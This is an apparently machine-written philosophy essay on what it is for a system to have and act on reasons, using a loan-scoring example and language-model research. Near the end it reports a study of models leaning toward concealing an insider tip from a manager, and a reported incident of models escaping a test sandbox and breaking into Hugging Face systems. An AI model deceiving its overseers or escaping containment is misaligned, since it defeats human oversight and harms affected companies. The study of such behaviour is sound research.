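# Whether reasoning requires understanding, and what it is for a system to have reasons

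## What are reasons, reasoning and understanding?

A reason, in the everyday sense, is an answer to the question "why?". People ask why a judge ruled as she did, or why a doctor preferred one drug to another. Philosophers study what makes such an answer correct, and what someone must be able to do to have reasons and to reason from them. Nearly all of that work has been about humans. Computer programs now make or shape many of the same decisions, and some produce an explanation in fluent sentences when asked why.

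A lender might use a model to decide on loans. The model is a program that scores applicants based on their income, existing debt and postcode. Engineers adjusted it using the records of past borrowers until its scores roughly tracked who repaid. The lender refuses applicants who score below a certain number, and one of them asks why she was refused.

Her question can mean at least three things. She may be asking what, if anything, justified turning her down, or what the decision-maker took to justify it. Or she may be asking what caused it, meaning what in her file and in the program's workings put her score below the cutoff. The lender could answer any one of these questions truthfully and fully without answering the others.

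### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers use the term *normative reason* for a fact that counts in favour of a choice or belief, whether or not anyone notices it. If the applicant's debts already take up most of her pay, that fact favours refusing her, even if nobody has opened the file. Normative reasons can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason outweighs the other. The applicant may likewise have heavy debts and a very secure salary. So "there was a reason to refuse you" is a weaker claim than "it was right to refuse you", and lenders do not always distinguish the two in their letters.

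A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which someone actually based a choice, whether or not it was a good reason. Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant because he thinks people from her part of town don't pay their debts. That is his motivating reason, even if it is false and even if her own debts would have justified the refusal. A *reason explanation* is one that cites a motivating reason.

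An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why the choice came about, including causes the chooser would never cite. If the officer refused partly because he had read an alarming newspaper story about the district that morning, the story is an explanatory reason for the refusal, though he would not offer it as his ground.

One fact can be a reason of all three kinds. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, describes Ada, who goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The lecture favours her going, is what she goes for, and explains why she goes. Her *knowing* about the lecture also explains why she goes, but it is not what attracts her to the college. Alvarez therefore treats the three kinds as roles that a reason can play, each tied to its own question, rather than as three sorts of object.

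*Othello* illustrates the difference between normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, so her supposed infidelity gives him no normative reason to kill her (and infidelity could never favour murder anyway). His motivating reason is the false consideration that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he *believes* this explains the killing. His jealousy also explains a good deal, but it isn't a consideration that he weighs.

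Two of the three kinds of reason are easy to find in the case of the lender's model. There may well be facts that favour refusing the applicant, and there is certainly a causal explanation of her low score. A motivating reason is harder to find, because nobody at the lender looked at her file. The managers had reasons for buying the model, presumably that it was cheap and predicted defaults well, but those are reasons for a policy, not for refusing her in particular. Whether anything in the model could count as the consideration on which it refused her depends on what makes a reason the operative one, and there are rival theories of that.

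It also depends on what sort of thing a motivating reason is. For much of the last century the dominant view, which owes most to Donald Davidson's work of 1963, held that it is a mental state, or more exactly a pair of them: a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On that view a program without mental states has no motivating reasons, and the matter ends there. The view has since lost ground. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, critics object that Othello, when he deliberates, thinks about what Desdemona has done and not about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason. Good reasons are facts, a mental state is not a fact, and so if our motivating reasons were mental states we could never act for a good one. The critics conclude that the reason is *what* the person believes and not the believing of it. (They then disagree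 about false beliefs. Alvarez holds that Othello had only an apparent reason, while others say that he had a reason and it was false. The wider usage is the handier one for the loan officer, who may well be wrong about that part of town.)

This change of view gives weaker support to the idea that machines can act for reasons than it may seem to. Most accounts still require the agent to believe or know the consideration, or to have some similar relation to it, and it is far from obvious how a scoring program could meet this requirement.

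Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use a story to show how little a causal answer can help. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network has given her a poor credit score. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with about 150,000 weighted connections, and describes how programmers trained it on old cases that human assessors had scored. It also lets her watch the network process her data layer by layer and produce the score. This information is all accurate and part of the explanation of her score, yet she cannot tell whether her income, her late card payments or her taste in French film lowered it. The network is an *opaque model*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even with full access to it.

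Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason. They leave open whether an AI explanation should resemble a person's motivating reasons or the explanatory kind, but they hold that on any answer, reasons must have content. A reason for refusing Lucie has to be about something, such as her income. A number halfway through a calculation is not about anything until someone can explain what it stands for.

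### Reasoning and understanding

The words "reason" and "reasoning" are easily confused. A reason is a consideration, whereas reasoning is the process of moving from premises to a conclusion. The conclusion may be a belief (that she will not be able to repay) or a decision (to refuse her). In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe practical reasoning as settling, through reflection, what one is to do.

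Reasons and reasoning can each occur without the other. A normative reason can exist without anyone noticing it, and then it plays no part in anyone's reasoning. Someone can also reason flawlessly from false premises and reach a conclusion that no fact supports. And people often act for reasons without any deliberation they could report. Alvarez allows for this when she says that motivating reasons are the premises of the practical reasoning, "if any", behind an action. But when someone does reason their way to a choice, the considerations they start from are candidates for their motivating reasons.

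It is harder to say which processes count as reasoning. The lender's model uses arithmetic to turn three inputs into a score, and a thermostat clicks in response to temperature, but hardly anyone would call the click a conclusion. Some philosophers draw the line with a *taking condition*, under which a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This condition ties reasoning closely to understanding.

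*Understanding* is grasping how facts or ideas depend on one another, well enough to use that dependence in new cases. Philosophers usually contrast it with knowing that something is so. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* starts from the difference between knowing that an eclipse occurred and understanding why it did. Similarly, someone who glances out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing anything about what causes rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

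Someone may know the reason why something is true and still not understand why it is true. Alison Hills, whose view the encyclopedia describes, considers someone who has heard that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may accept this on trust, with only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion, and be unable to work with the connection, for instance to draw further inferences from it. A trainee at the lender could be in the same state. He knows from the manual that high debt means refusal because it makes default more likely. Then an applicant comes in with a large debt whose repayments shrink whenever her income does. If the trainee understands why debt matters, he can see that this debt matters less, but if he only knows what the manual says, he refuses her.

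Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities, such as keeping track of the truth as circumstances change, so knowledge and understanding differ less than the example of the mechanic suggests. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be articulate. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to state one's reasons, and finds it odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War but cannot explain anything about it. Grimm holds that understanding can be inarticulate. If he is right, failing to explain a choice is weaker evidence of failing to understand it than it seems.

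Understanding is also distinct from the conscious "aha" experience of things falling into place. Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It is easy to believe that it isn't sufficient. Conspiracy theories give their followers a strong sense of having understood, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedalling drives a bicycle, when they are quite wrong. De Regt's point means that we can test for understanding by what someone can do with new cases, without first settling what, if anything, it is like to be them. It does not settle whether something with no experience at all could understand anything.

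### Language models and their explanations

A *language model* is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to do a single task, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe as predicting the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. Given "The best pet is a", the model assigns a probability to "dog", "cat" and every other token it has. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can learn little from the training task about *how* a model carries it out, so the task doesn't show that the model only matches word patterns. A table of word counts and a working representation of the subject matter could both produce good predictions, and we have to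 look inside the model to tell which it uses.

A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked whether an applicant can afford a loan might write out her monthly income, subtract her debt payments, compare the remainder with the new instalment, and then give a verdict. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the steps can influence the verdict. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, since a model could produce the same verdict without them.

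Suppose the lender adds a language model to write its letters, and the applicant's letter gives her high debts relative to her income as the reason for refusal. She finds this sensible. But her postcode also lowered her score, and with the same income and debts she would have got the loan at an address across the river. The letter is plausible but unfaithful. A *faithful explanation* names the factors that in fact produced the output, whereas a plausible one merely sounds reasonable to people (*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, 2026). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes both from utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader do what she is trying to do. Sun warns that a readable but unfaithful explanation can give people unwarranted confidence in an output and hide the faults that an explanation ought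 to expose.

The question was what *caused* the refusal, but the unfaithful letter gives something that would have *justified* it. The letter is persuasive because the justification is decent. A faithful letter would have named the postcode, and the applicant might well have found that outrageous. An explanation can be faithful even if the factor it names was not a good reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses Sarkar's argument that a model's explanation of its own answer comes from the same process as the answer, with no access to information about that process, and so probably does not reflect genuine introspection. This argument gives reason to doubt such explanations but does not show that they are wrong, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour.

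Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) distinguishes six kinds of partial explanation for an AI output, three that relate it to features of the input and three that trace it to choices in the system's design. The postcode lowered the applicant's score, but somebody also decided to use postcodes as an input and to train the model on those particular loans. A letter could describe the inputs accurately without mentioning those decisions.

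The applicant's "why?" leaves two larger questions open. The first is whether reasoning requires understanding. A program might get from her income and debts to the correct verdict by steps a careful loan officer would approve, without understanding why debt affects repayment. Either it has reasoned without understanding, or it has not reasoned at all. The second question is whether reasons must be open to inspection. Cappelen and Dever point out that humans have long explained and justified their decisions without knowing how their brains are wired, so having a reason cannot in general require seeing the mechanism behind it. It is less clear whether we should allow the same for a lender's model, and what the applicant, or the law on her behalf, may demand to see before she accepts the reason in the letter.

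## When is a consideration the reason for which a system chose?

A loan officer sees two marks against an applicant. She failed to repay a car loan three years ago, and she lives in a part of town he distrusts. He refuses her and records the car loan as his reason. But the car loan made no difference to his decision. He regularly approves people with worse credit records who live in areas he trusts, and he refused her because of her address. He thought both facts favoured refusing her, but he acted on only one of them.

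Philosophers disagree about what makes the postcode the officer's reason. For Donald Davidson, it depends on what caused the refusal, and for Fred Dretske, on how an internal state comes to influence behaviour through learning. For Daniel Dennett, it depends on the pattern in what someone does. For Elizabeth Anscombe and Robert Brandom, it depends on how the officer responds to the question "why?" and what he must then defend or take back. These accounts lead to different conclusions about thermostats, chess programs and language models, and each requires different evidence.

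### Reasons as causes

The causal answer became standard with Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On Davidson's view, a reason is made up of a desire and a belief. The officer has both, since he wants to avoid bad loans and believes that refusing the applicant would avoid one. We could write these out as a short argument that shows what he saw in refusing. But we can write two such arguments, one mentioning the car loan and the other the postcode. He would accept both, and both end in a refusal, so we cannot use logic to determine which he acted on. Davidson's answer is that, to have acted on a reason, the officer must have "performed the action because he had the reason", and that this "because" is the ordinary causal one.

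Many philosophers at the time held that reasons explain actions without causing them. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm once we learn that he is signalling. Davidson agreed that this redescribes the action and fits it into a familiar pattern. But a driver might be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal, and yet raise his arm for some other reason, such as waving to a friend. It would then be false that he raised his arm in order to signal, even though that explanation fits the pattern.

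Davidson admitted that his argument rested largely on the lack of a good alternative, and others have since offered some. Carl Ginet proposed that the intention accompanying an act settles the agent's reason for it, whether or not the intention caused anything. If the officer intends, in refusing her, to keep people from that district off the books, the postcode is his reason. This works well when he has one clear intention. If he also intends to enforce the rule on defaults, we still want to know which intention was idle, and it is hard to say what "idle" means without talking about causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects instead that Davidson also has to say that some reasons motivate more strongly than others, in order to explain the cases his argument relies on, in which someone acts on one reason rather than another. His opponents can say the same, so his view has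 no advantage. That objection seems right as far as it goes, but his opponents still need to explain motivational strength without reducing it to causal strength.

An obvious way to find the cause of a decision is to change one item and hold the rest fixed. The officer would not have refused her if she had the same car loan but an address across the river, so the postcode made the difference. A second officer might also refuse her because of the postcode, but if the address had been respectable, he would have looked further and refused her because of the car loan. Changing the postcode would not change his decision, even though the postcode caused it. Davidson's condition concerns what actually caused the decision, and comparing outcomes is evidence of this that can mislead.

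A thermostat fails Davidson's test because it has no attitudes or beliefs, even though the cold causes its switch to close. A chess program is a harder case. It plays a move because its search gave that move the highest score, and engineers can trace the causes in more detail than anyone can trace the causes of a person's decision. But it is still disputed whether a score and a search amount to wanting and believing.

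To apply Davidson's account to a language model, we would need evidence that the model has beliefs and attitudes, and that they caused its output. The evidence that models have beliefs is weak. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes attempts to find beliefs with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some feature off a model's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that appeared to detect whether a model regarded a statement as true and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance. They had probably picked up a feature that only correlated with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

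In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) concludes that nobody will be able to identify a model's beliefs from its internals for the foreseeable future, and that neuroscientists cannot do this for people either. A brain scan might one day reveal that someone is representing the dog as being on the mat, but it would still be difficult to tell whether she believes this, wants it or dreads it. We accept that people have beliefs even though scanners cannot find them, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has none.

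Language models raise a special problem for Davidson's causal test because the software that chooses each next word from the model's scores often picks at random among the likelier ones. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Even when a model scored the true answer higher, the software returned the false one about one time in five if the selection rule left it available. Nothing in the model favoured that answer, so there is no point in looking for the model's reason for giving it. Anyone applying Davidson's test has to look at the scores as well as the words the software returned.

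### Wayward causes

Davidson later found a gap in his account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand opens. His desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it for that reason, or even intentionally.

The same can happen to our loan officer. He means to refuse the applicant because of her postcode, but the prospect of telling her flusters him so much that he clicks "decline" by accident. Something similar can happen in a program. Suppose the lender's software misreads any postcode with a space in it and, as a result, reads the next entry, her income, as zero. Her postcode then causes the refusal, but nobody would say that the program refused her on account of where she lives.

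One repair is to require that events follow the plan. Davidson discusses Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at his victim and misses, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong replied that a killing is intentional only if the death comes about roughly as the killer's practical reasoning had it, with the bullet he fires wounding the victim. That may deal with the pigs, but it doesn't help with the climber, because what goes wrong there happens before his hand moves. We could add that the desire and belief must first make him *want* to loosen his hold, but that want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to rationalise it. He still thought that reasons are causes, and gave up only the hope of defining action for a reason in causal terms.

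Others have been less pessimistic. Harry Frankfurt's test was whether the agent guides the movement as it happens, ready to correct it if it goes astray. The climber does not guide his hand when it opens. Christopher Peacocke required that the details of the action vary with its cause. If the climber had wanted to lower his partner by two metres, nervousness would still have opened his hand, whereas a man acting on that wish would have let out two metres of rope. A difficult case for Peacocke's condition is a neuroscientist who reads someone's intentions and works that person's muscles to match. The movements then follow the intentions in every detail, but it is unclear whose action it is.

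Peacocke's proposal is nevertheless useful for programs, because engineers can test for sensitivity. If the postcode works as a consideration, replacing it with one from a district where people repay more reliably should raise the score. In the program that misreads spaces, this change would not affect the score unless it happened to remove the space. A rise in the score is better evidence that the postcode was the program's reason than showing that it caused the refusal, though it does not show that the program has the attitudes Davidson required.

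### Reasons that come from learning

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) builds on Davidson. According to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior (2010)*, he accepts that reasons rationalise behaviour by causing it, and that reasons are states with content, such as beliefs and desires. He then has to explain how the *content* of a state could make any difference to what it causes. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken whatever the word she was singing meant. If beliefs move our limbs in the same way, by their physical properties alone, then their content makes no difference to what we do.

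Dretske's solution depends on distinguishing two sorts of cause. A *triggering cause* sets a process off at a particular moment. A *structuring cause* explains why the system's parts are connected in a way that lets the trigger start that process. When a thermostat turns on the furnace, the trigger is the drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the person who wired it up. She wired the metal strip to the furnace because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why the furnace comes on, but only through her knowledge and purposes, so the thermostat has no reason of its own.

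Learning can connect an internal state to an action without a person to wire it. A young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. Some state in the jay's brain indicates the presence of orange and black wings, and after this experience that state causes the bird to turn away. It comes to have this effect because of what it indicates. From then on it has the function of indicating something, and it can misrepresent, as when the jay turns away from a harmless butterfly with similar markings. Dretske held that in such a case what the state means explains what the animal does. He did not extend this to instincts, because natural selection fixed those connections in the jay's ancestors, and this bird's own state played no part in that.

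The loan officer fits the account if, for example, he came to refuse people from the district because three borrowers from there defaulted in his first year. A chess program may or may not fit. If programmers specify that an exposed king is worth minus half a pawn, an exposed king affects the program's moves because of what the programmers knew, as with the thermostat. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, is more like the jay. If something inside it registers an exposed king and steers its moves, it does so because this helped AlphaZero win earlier games. So two programs could play identically while only one of them plays for reasons.

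Language models learn, so on this account they could choose for reasons, and researchers can collect evidence on whether they do. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers train a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. So they erase only that information and check whether the model then gets verbs wrong. Lasri and colleagues did this and found that it does. Now suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe finds "plural" inside, and changing that one feature to "singular" corrects the verb. This is fairly good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject as plural and chose the verb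 on that basis. Millière and Buckner caution that to speak of error we need a theory of what the internal state is *for*, and for this they look to the history of learning, much as Dretske does.

The method also works outside grammar. Li and colleagues trained a model only on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. They could read the position on the board from the model's internal activity. When they changed one square in that internal record, the model chose a move that was legal on the altered board.

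However, a state can acquire its job by indicating something other than what we suppose. Suppose some pattern in the lender's letter-writing model becomes active when a file shows heavy debts, and makes a refusal more likely. If training gave it this role because lenders' letters about such files tend to contain the word "unfortunately", its job is to anticipate what lenders write, not to indicate that someone will struggle to repay. Mollo and Millière, as reported by Millière and Buckner, think a later stage of training can change this. Developers adjust a model using people's rankings of its answers, and since people prefer accurate answers, this may select internal states because they keep track of the world. That is plausible, but we can't tell whether it has happened to a particular state by looking only at what the state does now, because on this account a state's job depends on how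 it acquired it.

Many philosophers find that dependence on the past hard to accept. If an engineer typed in random numbers and by chance reproduced AlphaZero exactly, the copy would make the same moves through the same internal steps, but on Dretske's view it would have no reasons for any of them. Dretske was willing to accept consequences of this kind. Critics also say that past events, such as the jay's bad meal, did the structuring, and that the meaning of the jay's present state still plays no part in causing what it does.

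### Reasons as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett held that a system has beliefs, wants and reasons if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and other methods would be much more laborious or would miss something. To treat it this way is to take the *intentional stance*. We work out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what those beliefs and wants make sensible. Dennett did not think we had to look for the right internal state, but he insisted that the patterns we pick out this way are really there.

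Dennett's favourite example was the chess program. We predict its move by working out the best reply and expecting the program to find it, rather than by following the electricity. He also described a programmer who said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful, although the code contained nothing to that effect and the tendency came from many lower-level rules working together. On Dretske's account we would have to find the state responsible for the tendency, but Dennett thought there need not be one.

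We can just about treat a thermostat the same way. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett describes one that "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it (the quotation marks are his). But we can predict the thermostat equally well from the rule that it closes the switch when the strip bends this far, so talk of wants and thoughts gains us nothing. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, makes the same point about a pocket calculator, which is no easier to predict if we credit it with the goal of getting its sums right.

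On Dennett's view, we find the loan officer's reason by looking at his other decisions. He approves defaulters from across the river and refuses people with clean records from the applicant's district, so "he is keeping that district out" predicts his decisions better than "he is strict about defaults". Davidson's account leads to the same conclusion. The two views differ if the officer makes a single decision, resigns, and leaves no trace of how he would have treated anyone else. Davidson thinks that the postcode either caused the refusal or did not, even if no one could ever tell. A follower of Dennett can appeal to how the officer would have behaved, but will deny that there is any further fact about the officer's reason if no actual or possible behaviour separates the two explanations.

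Dennett also held that there can be reasons for what something does that nobody has ever grasped. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It has good reason to be doing this, since it will get all the food. That reason also explains why cuckoos do it, because those that did left more offspring. The chick doesn't understand the reason, and neither did anyone else until biologists worked it out. Dennett called such a reason a *free-floating rationale*, and he called the chick's sort of ability *competence without comprehension*. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he also applied the idea to machine learning.

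Training can work like this. Suppose the lender's program comes to give slightly lower scores to people who apply at three in the morning. There may be a reason why applying at that hour predicts default, and that reason may explain why the program ended up as it did, even though no one at the lender suspects it. Such a reason would be both normative and explanatory. It need not be a motivating reason, because the program, like the cuckoo, does not need to appreciate it. But there may be no such reason, since training picks up whatever correlated with repayment in the old records, including coincidences. Someone therefore has to show that a rationale exists before crediting the program with finding it.

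By Dennett's standard, we have evidence that a language model acts for a reason if citing that reason lets us predict what the model does in new kinds of cases. If the model that writes the lender's letters refuses applicants because of their debts, it should become more lenient when the debts shrink, and the order in which the file lists debts and income should make no difference. Models often fail such tests. Millière and Buckner report that models' answers can shift when someone merely rephrases the question, which counts against crediting them with stable beliefs. Cappelen and Dever nevertheless argued in 2025 that ordinary conversation provides enough evidence. They reason that we reliably and literally describe these systems as answering questions, and that answering requires beliefs and intentions, so our grounds for the description are also grounds for attributing beliefs and intentions.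 But the descriptions could be reliable in the sense that we all agree on them and still be false if taken to imply a mind.

It is also unclear which goal we should ascribe to a system. Dung thinks we can best predict large language models by ascribing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. But developers train a model to do this only at first and, as Millière and Buckner point out, later train it to do other things. If a company has turned a model into an assistant, we may well predict more of its behaviour by ascribing to it the goal of being helpful. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the difficulty is general, because Dennett tells us to ascribe whatever best explains behaviour without specifying which behaviour would show that a system is committed to anything.

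### Answering the question "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping, and if asked why he is pumping, he can say that he is doing it to poison the people inside. If he instead says "I didn't know I was doing that", he rejects the question, and he was not acting intentionally under that description. But "No particular reason" answers the question rather than rejecting it. The person answering doesn't usually learn his answer by watching himself, and Anscombe thought that this was part of what makes the action his.

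Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) adds that in answering, as in asserting anything, we undertake a *commitment*. Others may ask what entitles us to the assertion, point out that it is incompatible with something else we have said, and hold us to what follows from it. A parrot might learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person. Brandom denied that the parrot has claimed anything, because it does not treat "red" as ruling out "green" or as implying "coloured". On this view, a thermostat's click gives no reason, because the thermostat cannot defend or withdraw it. The same applies to a chess program that only outputs moves.

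The loan officer can play this game. His manager might ask why he approved a man with a worse default last week. He then has to find a relevant difference between the two applicants or give up the car loan as his ground. If he gives it up and has no other ground, he can't keep claiming that he was right to refuse her. But a clever officer could find a difference, defend his appeal to the car loan through a dozen questions, and honour every commitment he had made, even if the car loan wasn't why he refused her. Brandom's account covers what the officer is answerable for, but we still seem to need something like Davidson's condition to establish what he acted on.

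It also seems possible to act for a reason without being able to answer someone who asks why. Anscombe herself ascribed intentions to animals, such as a cat stalking a bird. Brandom was stricter, and held that full participation in giving and asking for reasons sets creatures like us apart.

Language models look more promising here than on the other accounts, because they can answer the question. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a short answer that Claude Sonnet gave when asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the model's opening position as a set of commitments, then tested them by having it restate its view in morally loaded terms and suppose a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not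 clearly take back what it had said. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools people use in exchanging reasons, and that the systems are not yet unambiguous participants in that exchange. One answer from one model is weak evidence for a general conclusion, though the method would be easy to repeat on a larger scale.

A fuller test would look at what a system does after it withdraws a reason. If the letter-writing model concedes that the applicant's debt should not count because her repayments fall with her income, it ought to reconsider the refusal and treat the next such applicant in the same way. The second requirement is hard to meet for a system that begins each conversation with no memory of the last. The officer would still be bound by such a concession the next day, but if the model makes it, only the lender may be able to ensure that it is applied to later applicants.

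Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for whether a machine is committed to something, starting from Akeel Bilgrami's point that a commitment is more than a tendency to behave in some way. People who sometimes eat animal products can still be committed to avoiding them, provided they are prepared to criticise themselves and try to do better. To test for the corresponding capacity in a machine, Fleig-Goldstein looks at whether it keeps doing as well as its resources allow when those resources change. A system committed to an aim should find a new method when it has less memory to work with, for instance. He claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment, and stays neutral on whether it also requires inner beliefs. The sufficiency claim is the more doubtful. A burglar's software might adapt well to every limit on its memory while searching for unlocked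 doors, which would show that it was good at finding them, but it is less clear that this would show the software holds itself to a standard.

### Whether the objective is the model's own

In a September 2026 preprint, Shkolnikov argues that even if an experiment showed that an objective caused a model's behaviour in the right way, this would not make the objective the model's own.

Shkolnikov's main experiments use a story that Scheurer and colleagues devised in 2023. A trading system named Alpha receives a tip about an unannounced merger and buys shares. A manager, Amy, is about to ask whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov gave this story to two models, Gemma and Qwen, whose internal scores anyone can inspect, and measured how strongly each leaned towards the answer that conceals the tip before it produced any words.

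He first varied what Amy knew. Gemma leaned towards concealment by 33 percentage points more, and Qwen by 13 points more, when the story said that she had no idea where the trade came from than when it said she had already seen the tip. He had arranged that nothing financial depended on the answer, so whether there was anyone to mislead made a difference in itself. But the size of the difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were phrased positively, and only 8 points and 1 point when they were phrased negatively.

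He then told some of the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns. This instruction should have made a model that was really pursuing the objective less inclined to conceal when concealment would cost Alpha its gains. With positively worded questions, the instruction made Gemma 12 points more inclined to conceal when concealment paid, but also 3 points more inclined when it did not. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The models seem to have picked up the manner of a ruthless trader more than the aim. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because his checks suggested that the models had not properly registered which answer would cost money.

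Finally, Shkolnikov compared giving a model only a motive for concealment with also telling it how to conceal, by describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the lean towards concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This does not show that the models could never have devised the tactic themselves, and Shkolnikov does not claim that it does.

His argument about ownership goes beyond these results. A model's behaviour depends on its training and the text it receives, with some randomness in the choice of words, and randomness does not supply an objective. So whenever a model appears to pursue an aim, we can explain its behaviour by an aim that came from the prompt, the training or the software around it, without adding an aim of the model's own. He applies this to the July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped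 their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The task prompt gave them an objective, and the surrounding software kept prompting them to continue. He regards the episode as strong evidence of what such models can do and how hard they are to control, but not of malice.

Shkolnikov compares his standard with Davidson's distinction between a reason that would rationalise an action and the reason for which someone performs it. The comparison is limited because Davidson's condition concerns whether a reason caused the action, not where the reason came from. The loan officer's reasons are still his own even if he got his distrust of the district from his father and his dislike of bad loans from the bank's training course. If an outside source were enough to disqualify an objective, most human objectives would be disqualified too, since we could trace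 them to genes, upbringing and circumstances. Shkolnikov would presumably reply that living things have an internal state that their surroundings do not fully specify, which he says is true even of bacteria. But a trained model also has an internal state that the prompt does not specify. He counts training as an outside source, whereas on Dretske's account learning is what gives a system reasons of its own.

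The argument is stronger as a warning about evidence. If an experimenter writes an objective into a prompt and the model acts on it, the experimenter has not learned what the model would pursue without the prompt. As a partial check, Shkolnikov suggests removing the prompting or the surrounding software and seeing whether the pursuit stops. If it stops, the objective came from whatever was removed. If the model continues, that proves little, because a model with no objective also keeps producing text until something stops it.

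Dung offers a different idea of what makes a reason a system's own. He describes agency along five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without prompting, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. A system can score high on some and low on others, so we need not classify everything as either an agent or a mere tool. A chess engine pursues goals in Dennett's undemanding sense, which gives it some score on the first dimension but doesn't count toward acting for reasons.

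Patrick Butlin argues that some learning systems already act for reasons. They represent what each action would lead to and how good that would be, and choose accordingly, so they act on facts that favour their actions, given their goals. Dung thinks this standard is too weak. Our brains run similar calculations to control our muscles, but we cannot call these to mind or reflect on them, so they are not *our* reasons for anything. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also consider its reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them. Its beliefs must be separable from its wants, combine with one another, and change in the light of new evidence, but they need not be exactly like ours. A system can meet these demands to a greater or lesser extent, so acting for reasons comes in degrees on this approach, and present systems could have some of what it requires but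 not all.

Dung presents beliefs and reflection as enough for acting on reasons, and leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify. He is wise to do so, because the loan officer may never have asked himself whether a postcode is a good reason to refuse anybody, and it was still his reason. Dung's condition is the *ability* to reflect, which the officer has but doesn't use. A language model will critique its own grounds on request, so the corresponding test is whether the critique ever changes its later decisions.

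## Does reasoning require grasping why a conclusion follows?

Dung looks for the ability to consider one's reasons as reasons. Many philosophers think reasoning itself requires something similar. They hold that a thinker who draws a conclusion must in some way appreciate that it follows.

Suppose a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses an example like this to pick out the reasoning he wants to explain. This reasoning is quick and takes little effort, but it is conscious, and Boghossian places it between the automatic processes that psychologists call System 1 and the effortful concentration that they call System 2. Something made the man's third thought a conclusion from the first two, rather than just the thought that came next.

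### The case for saying yes

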